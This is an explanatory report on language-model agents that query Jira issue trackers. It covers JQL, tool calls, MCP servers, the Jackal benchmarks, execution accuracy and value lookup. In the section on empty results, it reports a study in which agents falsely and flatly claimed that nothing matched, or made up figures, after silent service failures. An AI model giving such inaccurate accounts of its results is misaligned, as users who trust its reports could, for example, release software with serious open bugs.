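# Language Models as Agents on Workplace Issue Trackers: Tool Use, Value Grounding and Reproducibility

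## Issue trackers, tool calls and how agents are scored

An issue tracker is software that a team uses to record its bugs, tasks and requests. Each is a separate entry, called an issue, with details such as its status and the person responsible. Montgomery (2025), in *Issue Tracking Ecosystems*, writes that few software organisations lack an issue tracker and that Jira, made by Atlassian, is the most popular one in industry.

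Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now use other software to search an issue tracker and edit its records. A model that takes several such steps towards a goal is called an agent. A user might ask an agent to find every crash report updated since January, or to move all of them to the next release. The agent can misread the request, search for a version name that does not exist, change the wrong record, or answer the same question differently the next day. Explaining how these failures are measured requires a few terms from Jira and from language model testing.

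### An issue and its fields

QTBUG is one of 22 projects in the Jira instance on which researchers have run the most direct tests of these agents. (An instance is one organisation's installation of the tracker, with its own projects, fields and stored values.) In an invented QTBUG bug report, the issue type is Bug and the priority is "P1: Critical". The component, the part of the code at fault, is "Core: QString and Unicode". The affected version, where someone found the fault, is "6.4.0 Beta1", and the fix version, the release due to contain the repair, is "6.6.0 Beta3". The one-line summary is "Crash when converting an empty string", and a longer description contains the steps to reproduce the crash and an error log.

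For a language model, these fields differ most in how far their values can be known in advance. Priority has a short list of allowed values that is the same across the instance. In *Agentic Jackal*, a study of agents that search Jira, Murali, Gulati and colleagues (2026) counted seven priority levels, 15 issue types and nine resolutions (reasons for closing an issue), and wrote them all into the model's instructions. These lists can differ between instances, so a priority called "P1: Critical" in this one may be called "High" in another.

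Component and fix version are also categorical fields, which accept only values from a stored list, but their lists are long and vary by project and instance. QTBUG has 214 components, and each project has at least 397 fix versions. Murali and colleagues left these values out of the instructions. A model that has never seen the list cannot infer that the team files string handling under "Core: QString and Unicode" rather than "Strings". Value grounding means finding the exact stored value that a user's words refer to.

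Summary and description are free text, so there is no list to consult. According to Atlassian's *JQL fields*, a query can look for a word within a summary or description, but for a component or version it must give the stored value itself or the number Jira assigned to it.

Atlassian is currently renaming "issue" to "work item" and "project" to "space". Existing queries keep working, and the research still uses the old words.

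### Reading a query

Searches of Jira use the Jira Query Language, or JQL. Here, with its clauses in a different order, is a query that Murali and colleagues pair with the request "Bugs with priority and crash in description updated since 2025":

`issuetype in ("Bug") AND description ~ "crash" AND priority is not EMPTY AND updated >= "2025-01-01"`

The query has four clauses joined by AND, so an issue must satisfy all of them. Each clause consists of a field, an operator and one or more values, which is the basic pattern in Atlassian's *What is advanced search in Jira Cloud?*

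- `issuetype in ("Bug")` keeps issues whose type is on the list in brackets. The list has one entry here, so `issuetype = Bug` would do the same job.
- `description ~ "crash"` keeps issues whose description contains the word. The tilde is the "contains" operator.
- `priority is not EMPTY` keeps issues that have any priority at all.
- `updated >= "2025-01-01"` keeps issues that someone last changed on or after 1 January 2025. Jira takes a date without a time to mean midnight in the searcher's own time zone, so two colleagues on different continents can get slightly different lists from the same query.

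JQL only finds issues. To edit one, software has to use a different operation.

### How a model uses a tool

A language model by itself produces only text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". To use a tool, the model emits a tool call, which is a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments. Other software carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation.

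Suppose a user types the crash request above. The application passes it to the model together with some standing instructions and a description of each tool: what it is for and what arguments it takes. The model's reply can then be ordinary text or a tool call, which might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "jira_search",
  "arguments": {
    "jql": "updated >= \"2025-01-01\" AND issuetype = Bug AND description ~ \"crash\""
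  }
}
```

The application runs the search in Jira and adds the result to the conversation. In the agent that Murali and colleagues built, the result is the keys of the matching issues (identifiers such as QTBUG-1234) and their total number, or Jira's error message if the query is invalid. The application then calls the model again with the longer conversation. The model may make another call, perhaps with a corrected query, or answer the user. OpenAI's *function calling* guide describes the same cycle, which an application can repeat for as many calls as the task needs.

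In *Agentic Jackal*, the loop ends when the model replies without a tool call, which the researchers treat as the model's acceptance of its latest result. They also set a limit of 25 steps, about 12 rounds of tool calls, and counted any run that reached it as a failure. No separate program checks the final query before the user gets it. The call above, for example, is missing the clause about priority, but Jira would run it without an error.

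### What an MCP server adds

Without a common standard, developers have to write separate software to connect each AI application to each issue tracker, such as Jira. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). An MCP server is a program that offers one system's operations in a standard form, so any application that supports the protocol can use it.

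The application sends the server two main kinds of message. The first asks which tools are available, and the server returns each tool's name, description and a formal definition of the arguments it accepts. The application sends the second when the model emits a tool call. It contains the tool's name and arguments, and the server runs the operation and returns the result. The model never contacts the server directly.

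The Model Context Protocol specification also separates two kinds of error. A call to a tool that does not exist is an error in the request itself, which the model probably cannot fix. A date in the wrong format produces an ordinary result with an error flag and an explanation, which the specification recommends passing to the model so that it can try again. These explanations help only with queries that fail, because a valid search for the wrong component returns a result with no error flag.

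The Model Context Protocol (2026) dropped sessions in the version released on July 28, 2026, so each request is now independent. To keep track of something between calls, a server returns an identifier that the model must supply in its next call. A server can also answer a call by asking for more input, such as a missing detail or the user's confirmation, which matters most for operations that change or delete records. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call.

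*Agentic Jackal* gave its models 16 tools from Atlassian's MCP server for Jira, plus one the researchers wrote. In the tests, the models used the server only to search.

### Agents as a Jira product

Atlassian now sells Jira as a place to direct agents. *Using Jira for agentic engineering*, an undated Atlassian guide that is also marketing, describes assigning an issue to an agent much as one would assign it to a colleague. It lists Claude, Cursor, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Atlassian's own Jira Coding Agent as choices, though a separate undated Atlassian announcement lists Codex as "coming soon". An automation rule can also start an agent when an issue reaches a certain status. These are mainly coding agents, which take the issue as their instructions and propose a change to the code. Jira then links that change to the issue. A team can set up its workflow to require a person's approval before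 the issue moves to "done".

According to the guide, Jira does not guarantee that the output is correct. In its more optimistic announcement, Atlassian reports that agents in internal benchmarking gave 44% more accurate results and used 48% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) when they could draw on the company's map of a customer's work, people and code. Atlassian does not name the tasks or models or define accuracy, so these results cannot be compared with the published experiments.

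Atlassian has also added AI to search. When a user's JQL query contains an error, Jira can suggest a correction for the user to accept.

### Scoring an agent

To score a search, a benchmark needs a gold query, which serves as the correct answer. Checking whether the model's query has the same text works badly because JQL has many ways to ask for the same thing. For example, `reporter = jsmith or reporter = jbrown`, from Atlassian's *JQL keywords*, finds exactly the same issues as `reporter in (jsmith, jbrown)`. Clauses joined by AND can also come in any order.

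In *Jackal*, the benchmark on which *Agentic Jackal* builds, Frank, Gulati and colleagues (2025) compared scoring queries by their text with scoring them by the issues they return. On average across 23 models, only 0.08% of queries matched the gold query character for character, and 9.9% matched after the researchers standardized spacing and the form of operators and keywords, but 51.7% returned the right issues. Even the more forgiving text comparison would therefore have failed about four in five correct queries.

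The better measure is execution accuracy, the share of requests for which the model's query returns the same set of issues as the gold query. For *N* requests, with $q_i$ the gold query, $\hat{q}_i$ the model's query and $R(q)$ the set of issues that a query returns:

$$\text{execution accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[R(\hat{q}_i) = R(q_i)\right]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise, so a query that finds 49 of 50 issues scores the same as one that finds none.

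Execution accuracy can score a wrong query as correct, because two queries with different meanings can return the same issues by coincidence. If every recent crash bug happens to have a priority, the tool call that dropped the priority clause scores as correct. The same call might fail on another instance, or on the same instance a month later. Frank and colleagues discarded every gold query that returned no issues, so a model cannot score by returning none. They also ran both the gold query and the model's query against a frozen copy of the Jira instance, whereas Murali and colleagues used the live instance, where records can change between searches.

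When the user wants something changed, such as moving an issue to fix version "6.6.0 Beta3" and assigning it to a particular developer, there is no list of results to compare. State-based grading instead scores the agent by what has changed in the tracker's records after it finishes. The order of the agent's steps and its closing message do not affect the score, so an agent that reports success without having saved anything fails. The test is stricter when the grader inspects more of the tracker. If an agent made the right edit but also closed a second issue by mistake, checking only the first issue would miss the error, while comparing all the records would catch it. Each attempt also has to start from the same records, or changes left over from one attempt will affect the score of the next.

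A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the temperature setting controls how randomly it picks each token. At temperature 0 it should always pick the most probable token, though in practice the same request can still produce different output. In a single run, the model attempts each task once. Murali and colleagues tested their agents this way, using temperature 0 for models that supported it.

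## Writing a Jira query without tools

The simplest way to get a Jira query from a language model is to describe the tracker's fields, add the user's request and accept whatever the model writes. The model has one attempt and no access to Jira, so it cannot look up a version name or find out that its query returns nothing. Frank and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers built Jackal to measure how often this works, and tested 23 models in 2025.

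### Building the benchmark

Jackal contains 100,000 requests, each with a gold query. A program generated the queries first. It picked fields from a Jira instance with over 200,000 issues, gave each field a condition, and combined two to five of the resulting clauses into each query. The queries use 15 fields, including dates, issue type, priority, component and free text. Some clauses accept several values, such as `issuetype in ("Epic", "User Story", "Task", "Sub-task")`.

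Combining fields with a program can produce contradictory queries, so the researchers wrote rules to exclude them, such as a query for issues that are marked as fixed but were never assigned to anyone. They also discarded queries that returned no issues, so every gold query is valid and has an answer, though that answer may not be one that anyone would want.

A language model then wrote the requests. For each one it received a query and instructions for one of four styles, and people checked a sample of the results. Frank and colleagues illustrate the styles with this two-clause query, which finds new feature requests that nobody has changed for at least 90 days:

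`updated <= -90d AND issuetype in ("New Feature")`

- Literal (the benchmark's name is Semantically Exact): "Updated is less than or equal to 90 days ago", followed by "and issue type is New Feature".
- Long (Long NL, for natural language): the user is checking for "new feature requests that haven't been updated in the last 90 days" and adds a reason, which is to see whether any have stalled.
- Short (Short NL): "Stale new features".
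- Paraphrased (Semantically Similar): "Requests for new capabilities", limited to those that "haven't been changed in the last three months".

Across the benchmark, long requests average 42.8 words, literal ones 22.6, paraphrases 20.2 and short ones 6.7.

### What the 23 models scored

Frank and colleagues tested the models on 5,000 of the pairs, balanced by style and number of clauses. For each pair, a model received the request and a description of the fields, and returned one query. The main metric was execution accuracy. The researchers also compared the text of the model's query with the query in the pair, both as written (exact match) and after standardizing spacing, operators and keywords (canonical exact match).

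Comparing text lowers the scores and also changes which models look best. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o Mini had the highest canonical exact match, at 13.6%, but were only 14th and 17th by execution accuracy. Their queries were probably just formatted more like the gold queries.

The execution accuracy results were:

| Style of request | Average of 23 models | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best score by any model |
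|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 89.3% | 99.1% | 99.3% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Long | 74.2% | 86.0% | 86.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Short | 26.4% | 34.5% | 35.7% (o3 and o4-mini) |
| Paraphrased | 17.1% | 21.5% | 22.7% (GPT-5) |
| All four, weighted equally | 51.7% | 60.3% | 60.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

The paper's abstract is easy to misread. It gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score of 60.3% and then a score for each of the four styles, but those four scores, taken from the right-hand column of the table, come from several different models.

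Three weak models, Mixtral 8x7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, pull the averages down. They scored between 19% and 30% overall, and many of their queries were invalid JQL. Without them, the average rises to 94.6% for literal requests but only to 19.1% for paraphrases, so small models failing to write JQL does not explain the gap between styles. The top 13 models are within about three points of each other overall, and none of them reaches 23% on paraphrases.

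The stronger models rarely wrote invalid queries. Most of their failures were valid queries that returned either nothing or the wrong issues. According to Frank and colleagues, empty results were especially common for short requests, while paraphrases often led to the wrong issues. An empty list hints that something is wrong, but a user who cannot read JQL has little chance of spotting the mistake in a list of 40 plausible bugs.

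All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a baseline rather than a measure of what current models can do. Murali and colleagues repeated the test without tools in 2026, and their nine mostly newer models averaged 62.5% on 1,000 of Jackal's requests. Most of the increase from the earlier 51.7% may come from the choice of models and requests. GPT-4o and GPT-5 Mini, which were in both tests, improved less, from 58.9% to 64.3% and from 57.8% to 61.6% respectively.

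### Why the wording matters so much

A literal request contains almost everything the query needs. In the example, "updated" and "issue type" are the names of the fields, "New Feature" is the stored value, and "less than or equal to" is the operator in words. The clauses are also in the same order as in the query. The model only has to supply the syntax. For instance, "description contains crash" translates almost word for word into `description ~ "crash"`.

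The paraphrase doesn't name the fields or the value, so the model has to infer them. It is fairly easy to work out that "changed" refers to the `updated` field, but harder to work out that "new capabilities" means the issue type New Feature. Jackal's project names are those of the public tracker for Qt, a toolkit for building software, and Qt Project's *Jira Concepts* lists Suggestion, Requirement and Improvement as issue types alongside New Feature. A request for a new capability could reasonably be a Suggestion or a Requirement as well. The date can also cause an error. Three calendar months can be anything from 89 to 92 days, so a model that counts back by month may choose a slightly different cutoff from the gold query's 90 days, and the whole answer is wrong if even one issue falls between the two dates.

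This difficulty is deliberate. The language model was told to paraphrase without directly reusing field names or values, and to be creative while staying accurate. One example in its instructions inaccurately paraphrases `status = "Open"` as "Tickets that are still in progress". Open and In Progress are separate statuses in the Qt tracker, and an issue normally moves from Open to In Progress when somebody starts work on it. Status is not one of Jackal's 15 fields, so this mistake should not appear in the test. But the example was part of the guidance for every paraphrase, and a similar mistake with another field would produce a request that a model could answer correctly only by luck.

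Short requests fail for a different reason, which is that they leave out information the query needs. Nothing in "Stale new features" indicates 90 days rather than 60 or 180. Longer queries can lose more. One gold query has five clauses and finds epics, user stories, tasks and sub-tasks that nobody has updated since the start of 2025, with "error" in the description, at least one affected version and no resolution. Its short request, "Unresolved issues with error in description", covers only two of the five clauses, so even a perfect translation will almost certainly return too many issues.

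Long requests include the information that short ones leave out. They are conversational and give reasons that don't belong in the query, but they usually state every condition in words close to Jira's own. With this information included, the average score is 74.2%, nearly three times the score for short requests.

Because a query has to be right in every clause, the scores also make models look worse than they are at handling each condition. Suppose that a model gets each clause right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and that one wrong clause always changes the result. Jackal has equal numbers of queries with two, three, four and five clauses, so the expected accuracy is:

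$$\frac{p^2 + p^3 + p^4 + p^5}{4}$$

To produce the averages in the table, $p$ would have to be about 97% for literal requests, 92% for long ones, 66% for short ones and 57% for paraphrases. These are rough numbers, since some clauses are much harder than others and a wrong clause sometimes makes no difference to the result. But they suggest that a typical model gets more than half of the conditions in a paraphrase right, and fails because the query needs all of them to be right.

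### Would anyone ask for this?

A program chose the search conditions for Jackal's requests, and a language model then made up a reason for each search. None of the requests came from someone who needed an answer from Jira. Some are believable, such as the one for unassigned user stories from the last four weeks, but it is harder to imagine anyone needing the five-clause query about errors.

Dörschner, Jäkel and Binnig (2026), in *Towards More Realistic Natural Language Queries in Text-to-SQL Benchmarks*, criticise this method in tests of SQL, the standard language for querying databases. They argue that requests written from a query sound like the query. They instead gave 80 students a rough description of a database and a problem to solve, such as choosing a researcher to collaborate with, and asked them to write questions for the database. The students wrote 887, averaging 9.74 words.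 That length is much closer to Jackal's short requests than to any of the other styles, though the comparison is inexact because the students wrote in German.

Only 36% of the students' requests had one clear translation into SQL. About half were ambiguous, often because of a vague condition like "old and new employees", which has the same problem as "stale". The remaining 15% could not be translated, usually because they referred to information that the database did not contain. The share of clear requests barely changed after the students' lectures on SQL, going from 36.5% to 35.6%. Every gold query in Jackal returns something, so Jackal has no impossible requests and cannot test whether a model would tell a user that the tracker does not record what they are asking about.

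On this evidence, the 26.4% figure for short requests may be a better guide to everyday use than the overall average of 51.7%, though it may be too pessimistic. Someone who types "stale new features" would probably be happy with any sensible cutoff, but the benchmark accepts only results that match the gold query's cutoff. Some gold queries also make other arbitrary choices, such as whether to search the summary or the description.

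The paraphrases may also be unusually hard. Dörschner and colleagues found that students mostly repeated the words in the database description, even when a more common word was available. For every type of record they examined, at least 60% of mentions used the word from the description. People who work in a tracker every day probably pick up its labels in the same way, but Jackal's paraphrases deliberately avoid those labels.

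The overall score weights the four styles equally, but there is no particular reason to think that users write in them equally often. If half of a company's requests were short, a fifth long, a fifth paraphrased and a tenth literal, Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy would be about 49% instead of 60.3%. Anyone using Jackal to choose a model would do better to look at accuracy on the styles their own users write in.

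An earlier test did use requests from real work. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise Large Language Model Evaluation Benchmark*, took 218 requests from tasks in Rovo, Atlassian's chat assistant, and collected the correct JQL by hand. GPT-4o scored highest of the six models, at 54%. Four others scored between 43% and 49%, and the smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, scored 8.9%.

It is unclear what these percentages measure. Frank and colleagues describe the 54% as exact match, but Wang and colleagues call it only "accuracy". The highest exact match of any model on Jackal was 0.6%. If the 54% is exact match, Atlassian's queries must have been far simpler or more uniform than Jackal's. Outside researchers cannot check this because the data and scripts are not public.

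### A tracker that models may have seen

Jackal's Jira instance is almost certainly the Qt tracker or a copy of it. Frank and colleagues left the list of projects out of their paper "for confidentiality", but their sample prompts contain QTBUG, PYSIDE and QDS, which are the keys for Qt, Qt for Python and Qt Design Studio in Qt Project's *Jira Cloud migration*. The public list for the Qt tracker also has seven priorities and nine resolutions, the same numbers that Murali and colleagues counted in Jackal's instance.

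Anyone can browse that tracker without logging in, so its issues may well be in models' training data. Jira issues are also available in downloadable datasets. *An Alternative Issue Tracking Dataset of Public Jira Repositories* (Montgomery, Lüders and Maalej, 2022) provides 2.7 million issues from 16 public trackers. A model trained on thousands of Qt bug reports might know the component name "Core: QString and Unicode", but it could not have learned such names from a company's private tracker. Jackal's scores could therefore overestimate how well models would do on private trackers.

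No one has measured the size of this effect for Jackal. *DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran a related test on public bug reports from other projects, asking GPT-5.4 to find the faulty functions without showing it the code. The model identified 17.1% of them when it had the issue's ID and 21.1% when it did not, so the ID did not help it recall the answer, although the researchers could not rule out exposure in training.

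Jackal's gold queries were new in 2025, so the 23 models are unlikely to have memorized them. That is less certain for later models, because the requests and gold queries have been public since then.

Repeating the test has also become harder. The Qt Project moved its tracker to Atlassian's cloud in November 2025, and bulk changes during the move overwrote the "updated" date on every issue they touched, so a query such as `updated <= -90d` would now return different issues. Frank and colleagues released a frozen copy of their instance to avoid such problems, but Jira counts relative dates back from the day of the search. On a year-old copy, any query that requires `created >= -4w` returns nothing. A badly wrong query with that clause would therefore count as a match for the gold query, because both return an empty list, unless the tester also sets the clock back.

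## Running the query and revising it

Letting models run their queries in Jira and revise them improved the results only slightly. In Murali and colleagues' tests, average accuracy across nine models rose from 62.5% to 64.4%, while the average time per request rose from 4.8 to 32.4 seconds.

### One request through the loop

The agent's instructions list Jira's fields and their operators and give rules for common wordings. One such wording is "unresolved", which appears in "Unresolved issues with error in description", the short request whose gold query has five clauses. It means `resolution IS EMPTY`, while "urgent" usually means priority P1 or P2. For a text search, the model has to write one query that searches the summary and another that searches the description, then run the better one. It also has to make reasonable assumptions instead of asking the user questions.

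With these rules, the model might search for `resolution IS EMPTY AND description ~ "error"`. Jira can respond in three ways:

- It finds issues. The query is at least plausible, so the model can stop and return it.
- It finds no issues. A condition may be too strict, or a value may not exist in this instance, so the model can loosen or replace it and search again.
- It returns an error message. The model can then correct the field, value or syntax that the message identifies.

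Here Jira would return issues, and the model would probably stop. Its query would still lack three of the gold query's five conditions, but the model couldn't tell that from the results.

The agents had 17 tools but used only two, the Jira search and JiraAnchor. Murali and colleagues wrote JiraAnchor to look up stored values such as component names. Most runs took far fewer than the 25 steps allowed.

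### What nine models gained

In their first experiment, Murali and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 of Jackal's requests, 250 in each style. Each model answered them once without tools and once as an agent. The table gives execution accuracy in both conditions, the change for each style in percentage points, and the average number of tool calls per request.

| Model | Without tools | As an agent | Long | Short | Literal | Paraphrased | Tool calls |
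|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.8% | 71.0% | +6.7 | +17.3 | +5.9 | +2.8 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.1% | 67.1% | −2.4 | +9.1 | +1.2 | +3.9 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 61.6% | 63.8% | −3.5 | +6.3 | +2.0 | +4.0 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.4% | 65.3% | −3.5 | +4.7 | +2.0 | +4.4 | 1.5 |
| Pixtral Large | 53.7% | 55.4% | +3.6 | −0.8 | +12.6 | −8.7 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.9% | 67.0% | +4.0 | +0.8 | −0.4 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
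| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.3% | 64.4% | +3.9 | −2.3 | +4.3 | −1.6 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 63.0% | 62.4% | −2.7 | +2.8 | −6.7 | +4.4 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 64.3% | 63.4% | −3.2 | −2.4 | −0.4 | +2.4 | 1.2 |
| Average | 62.5% | 64.4% | +0.3 | +3.9 | +2.3 | +1.3 | 1.3 |

Seven models did better as agents and two did slightly worse. Gemini 3 Flash improved far more than any other model, and without it the average gain falls from 2.0 points to 1.2. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

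Scores on short requests improved most, from an average of 43.4% to 47.3%, although Gemini 3 Flash accounts for nearly half of that gain as well. The paper's abstract reports this as a 9.0% relative gain, which is the 3.9-point increase divided by the starting score. On long requests, five of the nine models got worse.

The starting score for short requests was well above the 26.4% average of the 23 earlier models, so changing the models and requests seems to have mattered more than the tools.

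OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since this experiment. No one appears to have published these models' scores on the benchmark, so it is unknown whether they make better use of the loop.

### Why the gain was so small

The agents rarely revised their queries. They averaged 1.3 tool calls per request, and running the first query takes one. If every run made at least one search, at most about three requests in ten involved a second call of any kind, including calls to look up values in JiraAnchor. Most runs ended once Jira returned issues for the first query.

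The stronger models in Frank and colleagues' test rarely wrote invalid JQL, so error messages could correct little. The same limit appears in research on SQL. In *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (2026), Qwen2.5-Coder-32B still got 672 questions wrong after a round of self-correction. For 640 of them, its query ran without an error, so the model had no error message to act on.

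Feedback can help more when the database can detect the model's mistake. *LitE-SQL* (2025) describes small models trained to correct their own SQL using the database's response. Their accuracy rose with each round of correction, and on BIRD, a widely used test of SQL writing, the first round helped most. Before correction, their most common execution error was naming a column that did not exist, which a database can easily report. The models in the Jira experiment had no such training, and their instructions already listed the valid field names.

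For most wrong queries, then, the agent had only a list of issues to judge by, and a wrong query can return a list as easily as a right one. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) measured how often this kind of evidence is misleading, using programs that agents wrote to reproduce figures from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. Under the best of four conditions, 18 of the 87 programs that ran (about one in five) gave a wrong answer. Under the worst, 46 of 71 did.

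Revising can also make a correct query wrong. Murali and colleagues attribute the negligible gain on long requests to "occasional over-refinement of already-correct queries", though they do not report how often it happened. This is surprising because a correct query in Jackal returns issues and no error, so an agent that changed one must have done so after a successful search. Designers of SQL correction software plan for this risk, and *MIRA* (2026) requires that the software not turn a correct query into an incorrect one. A Jira agent cannot follow that rule reliably because it has no gold query to check its own against.

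An agent in a loop can also fail in ways that a model writing a single query can't, by reaching the step limit or not calling the right tool. Murali and colleagues group these failures with malformed queries, and this category accounts for 45% of the agents' failures on literal requests. The agents failed on few literal requests, but these are also the requests that models without tools handle best.

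### Tools or better instructions?

The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from running queries, because the agents also received different instructions. Models without tools got the original Jackal prompt, which describes the fields. The agents' prompt added the rules about words like "unresolved", explained how affected version differs from fix version, and gave the procedure for choosing between summary and description. A model could follow all of these instructions without querying Jira. The agents also had JiraAnchor, so the instructions, the search and the value lookup all changed at once.

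GPT-5.2 and Pixtral Large averaged 1.0 tool calls, so they must almost never have revised a query after seeing its results. Yet Pixtral Large gained 12.6 points on literal requests and lost 8.7 on paraphrases, and GPT-5.2 gained 4.0 on long requests. Feedback from Jira cannot explain changes of that size in models that almost never acted on it. The new instructions or chance differences between the two runs are more likely causes.

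Feedback may well have helped the other models. Failed queries for short requests often return nothing, which an agent can notice more easily than a list of the wrong issues. That would explain why the agents gained 3.9 points on short requests but only 1.3 on paraphrases. But models that used the tools more did not clearly benefit more. GPT-OSS 120B made the most calls, at 1.7 per request, and its accuracy fell slightly.

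When a second attempt succeeds, the feedback may not be the reason. The Eurostat experiment compared agents that received a diagnosis of what had gone wrong with agents that simply tried again. Retries produced exactly the right answer in 14 of 20 cases (70%) with the diagnosis and 10 of 15 (67%) without it. These numbers are small, but they suggest that much of the benefit of a retry can come from the extra attempt itself.

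Murali and colleagues also describe DIN-SQL, an earlier system in which the model rereads its SQL without running it. Rereading added one to three points, about the same as the average gain here, although the two results come from different tests.

A fairer test would give the model without tools the same rules for interpreting requests as the agents, and would include an agent that could try again without seeing Jira's response. The researchers have released the transcripts of their runs, so others could at least count how many correct answers came after a revision and how many correct queries the agents revised into incorrect ones.

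### When no results is the right answer

An empty result is more useful to an agent in Jackal than it would be at work. Every gold query returned at least one record, so an empty result means the agent has made a mistake, unless the records have since changed. An agent can therefore do well by loosening its query until something appears.

This could be a bad habit in a real office. Someone who asks for unresolved blockers (bugs serious enough to hold up a release) in the next version probably hopes there are none. If an agent reacts to an empty list by dropping the version or including lower priorities, it will report problems the user did not ask about. *SafeQL* (2026), a system for correcting SQL, has the same difficulty. It follows the usual convention of treating empty results as errors, while acknowledging that such queries can be correct in practice.

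An empty list from Jira can have other causes. Atlassian's *Issue search*, the reference for developers who connect software to Jira's cloud version, explains that a search includes only issues the user has permission to see. Recent changes may also take time to appear. An agent that has just moved five bugs to a new version could search for them and find nothing, even though both the change and the query were correct. Developers can reduce this delay by listing the issues whose latest state the search must include.

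A made-up value produces an error in some versions of Jira and an empty list in others. Atlassian's *How to handle HTTP 400 Bad Request errors on Jira search* covers the version that companies run on their own servers, where a search for a project that does not exist produces the message "The value 'KANBAN3' does not exist for the field 'Project'", which an agent can act on immediately. But the newer search service for Jira's cloud version does not validate queries, according to a reply in the Atlassian developer forum thread *New JQL search API allows searching for trashed fields*, and Atlassian is removing the older service. In Murali and colleagues' second experiment, a search for the invented component "build tools" returned zero results.

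Error messages can be ambiguous too. When a query uses a field that Jira does not recognise, Jira reports that the field "does not exist or you do not have permission to view it". An agent that assumes a spelling mistake could waste several calls on a field that the user is not allowed to see. The forum reply suggests sending the query to a separate validation service, a partial remedy that would help an agent distinguish an invalid query from a valid one that matches nothing.

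Agents outside the benchmark often give up instead of loosening the query. *SilentProbe* (2026) tested agents on live services that can fail without returning an error. Of 192 runs, 94 ended with an empty result. The agents tried a different value in only 11 of those runs, and none of the 11 recovered any data. They mostly guessed synonyms, for instance replacing "information security" with "security" and then "cybersecurity", but the service accepted none of them.

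Most of the agents' answers contained some caution, but in 28% of the silent failures the agent said falsely and without qualification that nothing matched, and in 12% it made up a figure. For a Jira user, a false "there are no open blockers" could be worse than an error message, because it might lead a team to release software with a serious bug.

*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) reports similar faults in its own test software, which gave agents a database of 415 people to search. When an agent used query syntax that the software did not recognise, it received an empty list and concluded that there was nothing to do. When it used an unknown field name, the software ignored that condition and returned all 415 records, which the agent took to be a filtered list. Checking only whether the search returned something would have caught the first fault but not the second. The researchers discarded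 six pilot runs after finding these two faults and a third.

### What the extra search costs

The agents used an average of about 27,200 tokens per request, compared with 1,800 for a model without tools. They answered only about one more request in 50 correctly, so each additional correct answer took roughly 1.3 million extra tokens and 23 minutes of extra waiting over those 50 requests. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures are about 230,000 tokens and five and a half minutes. GPT-4o and GPT-OSS 120B also took longer and used more tokens with tools than without, but gave fewer correct answers.

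Repeated revision can explain very little of this token use. GPT-5.2 made only one tool call per request, yet its token use rose from 1,574 to 17,549. One likely reason is that every call to the model includes the full instructions and tool descriptions, even for the 15 tools that no agent used. Murali and colleagues suggest caching this repeated text to reduce the processing it requires.

Atlassian's *Supported tools*, updated in November 2026, lists 52 tools for Jira alone, only one of which runs JQL searches. Atlassian's server now describes a small set of tools at the start and lets the agent look up the rest when it needs them, so an agent built today might use fewer tokens than the one in the experiment.

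It might also be faster. In the second experiment, which had shorter instructions and simpler requests, GPT-5.2 without JiraAnchor again made one tool call per request but took 8.4 seconds instead of 29.4, so running a search and reading the result can take well under half a minute.

Murali and colleagues suggest using a single attempt for clear requests and saving the agent for ambiguous ones. Length would be a simple first way to tell them apart. Short requests in this experiment averaged 5.9 words, while every other style averaged more than 16. An application that used the agent only for short requests would keep about half of the average gain for roughly a quarter of the extra cost, assuming the agent costs about the same for every style.

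## Matching a user's words to stored values

To find work on data structures in the Qt tracker, a user has to search for the component "Core: Containers and Algorithms". Murali and colleagues pair this component with the request "Tasks related to data structures and their operations". Programmers often call data structures containers, and a good model can make that connection. Even so, it could reasonably write `component = "Containers"`, `component = "Data Structures"` or `component = "Core: Containers"`. The people who set up the tracker could just as well have chosen any of these names, but they didn't, so all three queries would fail.

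The stored name is a fact about one tracker instance, so a model that didn't see it in training has to look it up, however well it reasons.

A user's words can differ from a stored value in several ways. *Towards Universal Tabular Embeddings* (2026), which includes a test of this kind of matching, lists synonyms, abbreviations, typos and differently formatted dates. Version names in Jira also often have a suffix. For example, the stored value for version 7.0 of Qt is "7.0 (Next Major Release)".

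### How JiraAnchor looks up a value

JiraAnchor, the lookup tool that Murali and colleagues wrote, takes the name of a field, a phrase describing the value and, optionally, the projects to search. For example, the agent can ask for components in QTBUG that match "string handling". The tool then works in four steps:

1. It fetches every distinct value of the field in those projects from Jira. For components in QTBUG, there are 214.
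2. An embedding model turns the phrase and each value into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. These models learn to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings.
3. The tool calculates how similar the phrase's embedding is to that of each value, and ranks the values by this score.
4. It returns the ten highest-ranked values, spelled exactly as Jira stores them.

The score is the cosine similarity. If $\mathbf{u}$ is the embedding of the user's phrase and $\mathbf{v}$ is the embedding of a stored value, it is:

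$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\sum_j u_j v_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j u_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j v_j^2}}$$

The numerator is large when the two lists have high and low numbers in the same places. The denominator removes the effect of the lists' overall size, so the score always lies between −1 and 1. The score is useful for ranking values, but a score of 0.5 does not mean that a value has a 50% chance of being right. JiraAnchor returns its ten closest values even if none is close, so a user who asks about a nonexistent component still gets ten candidates.

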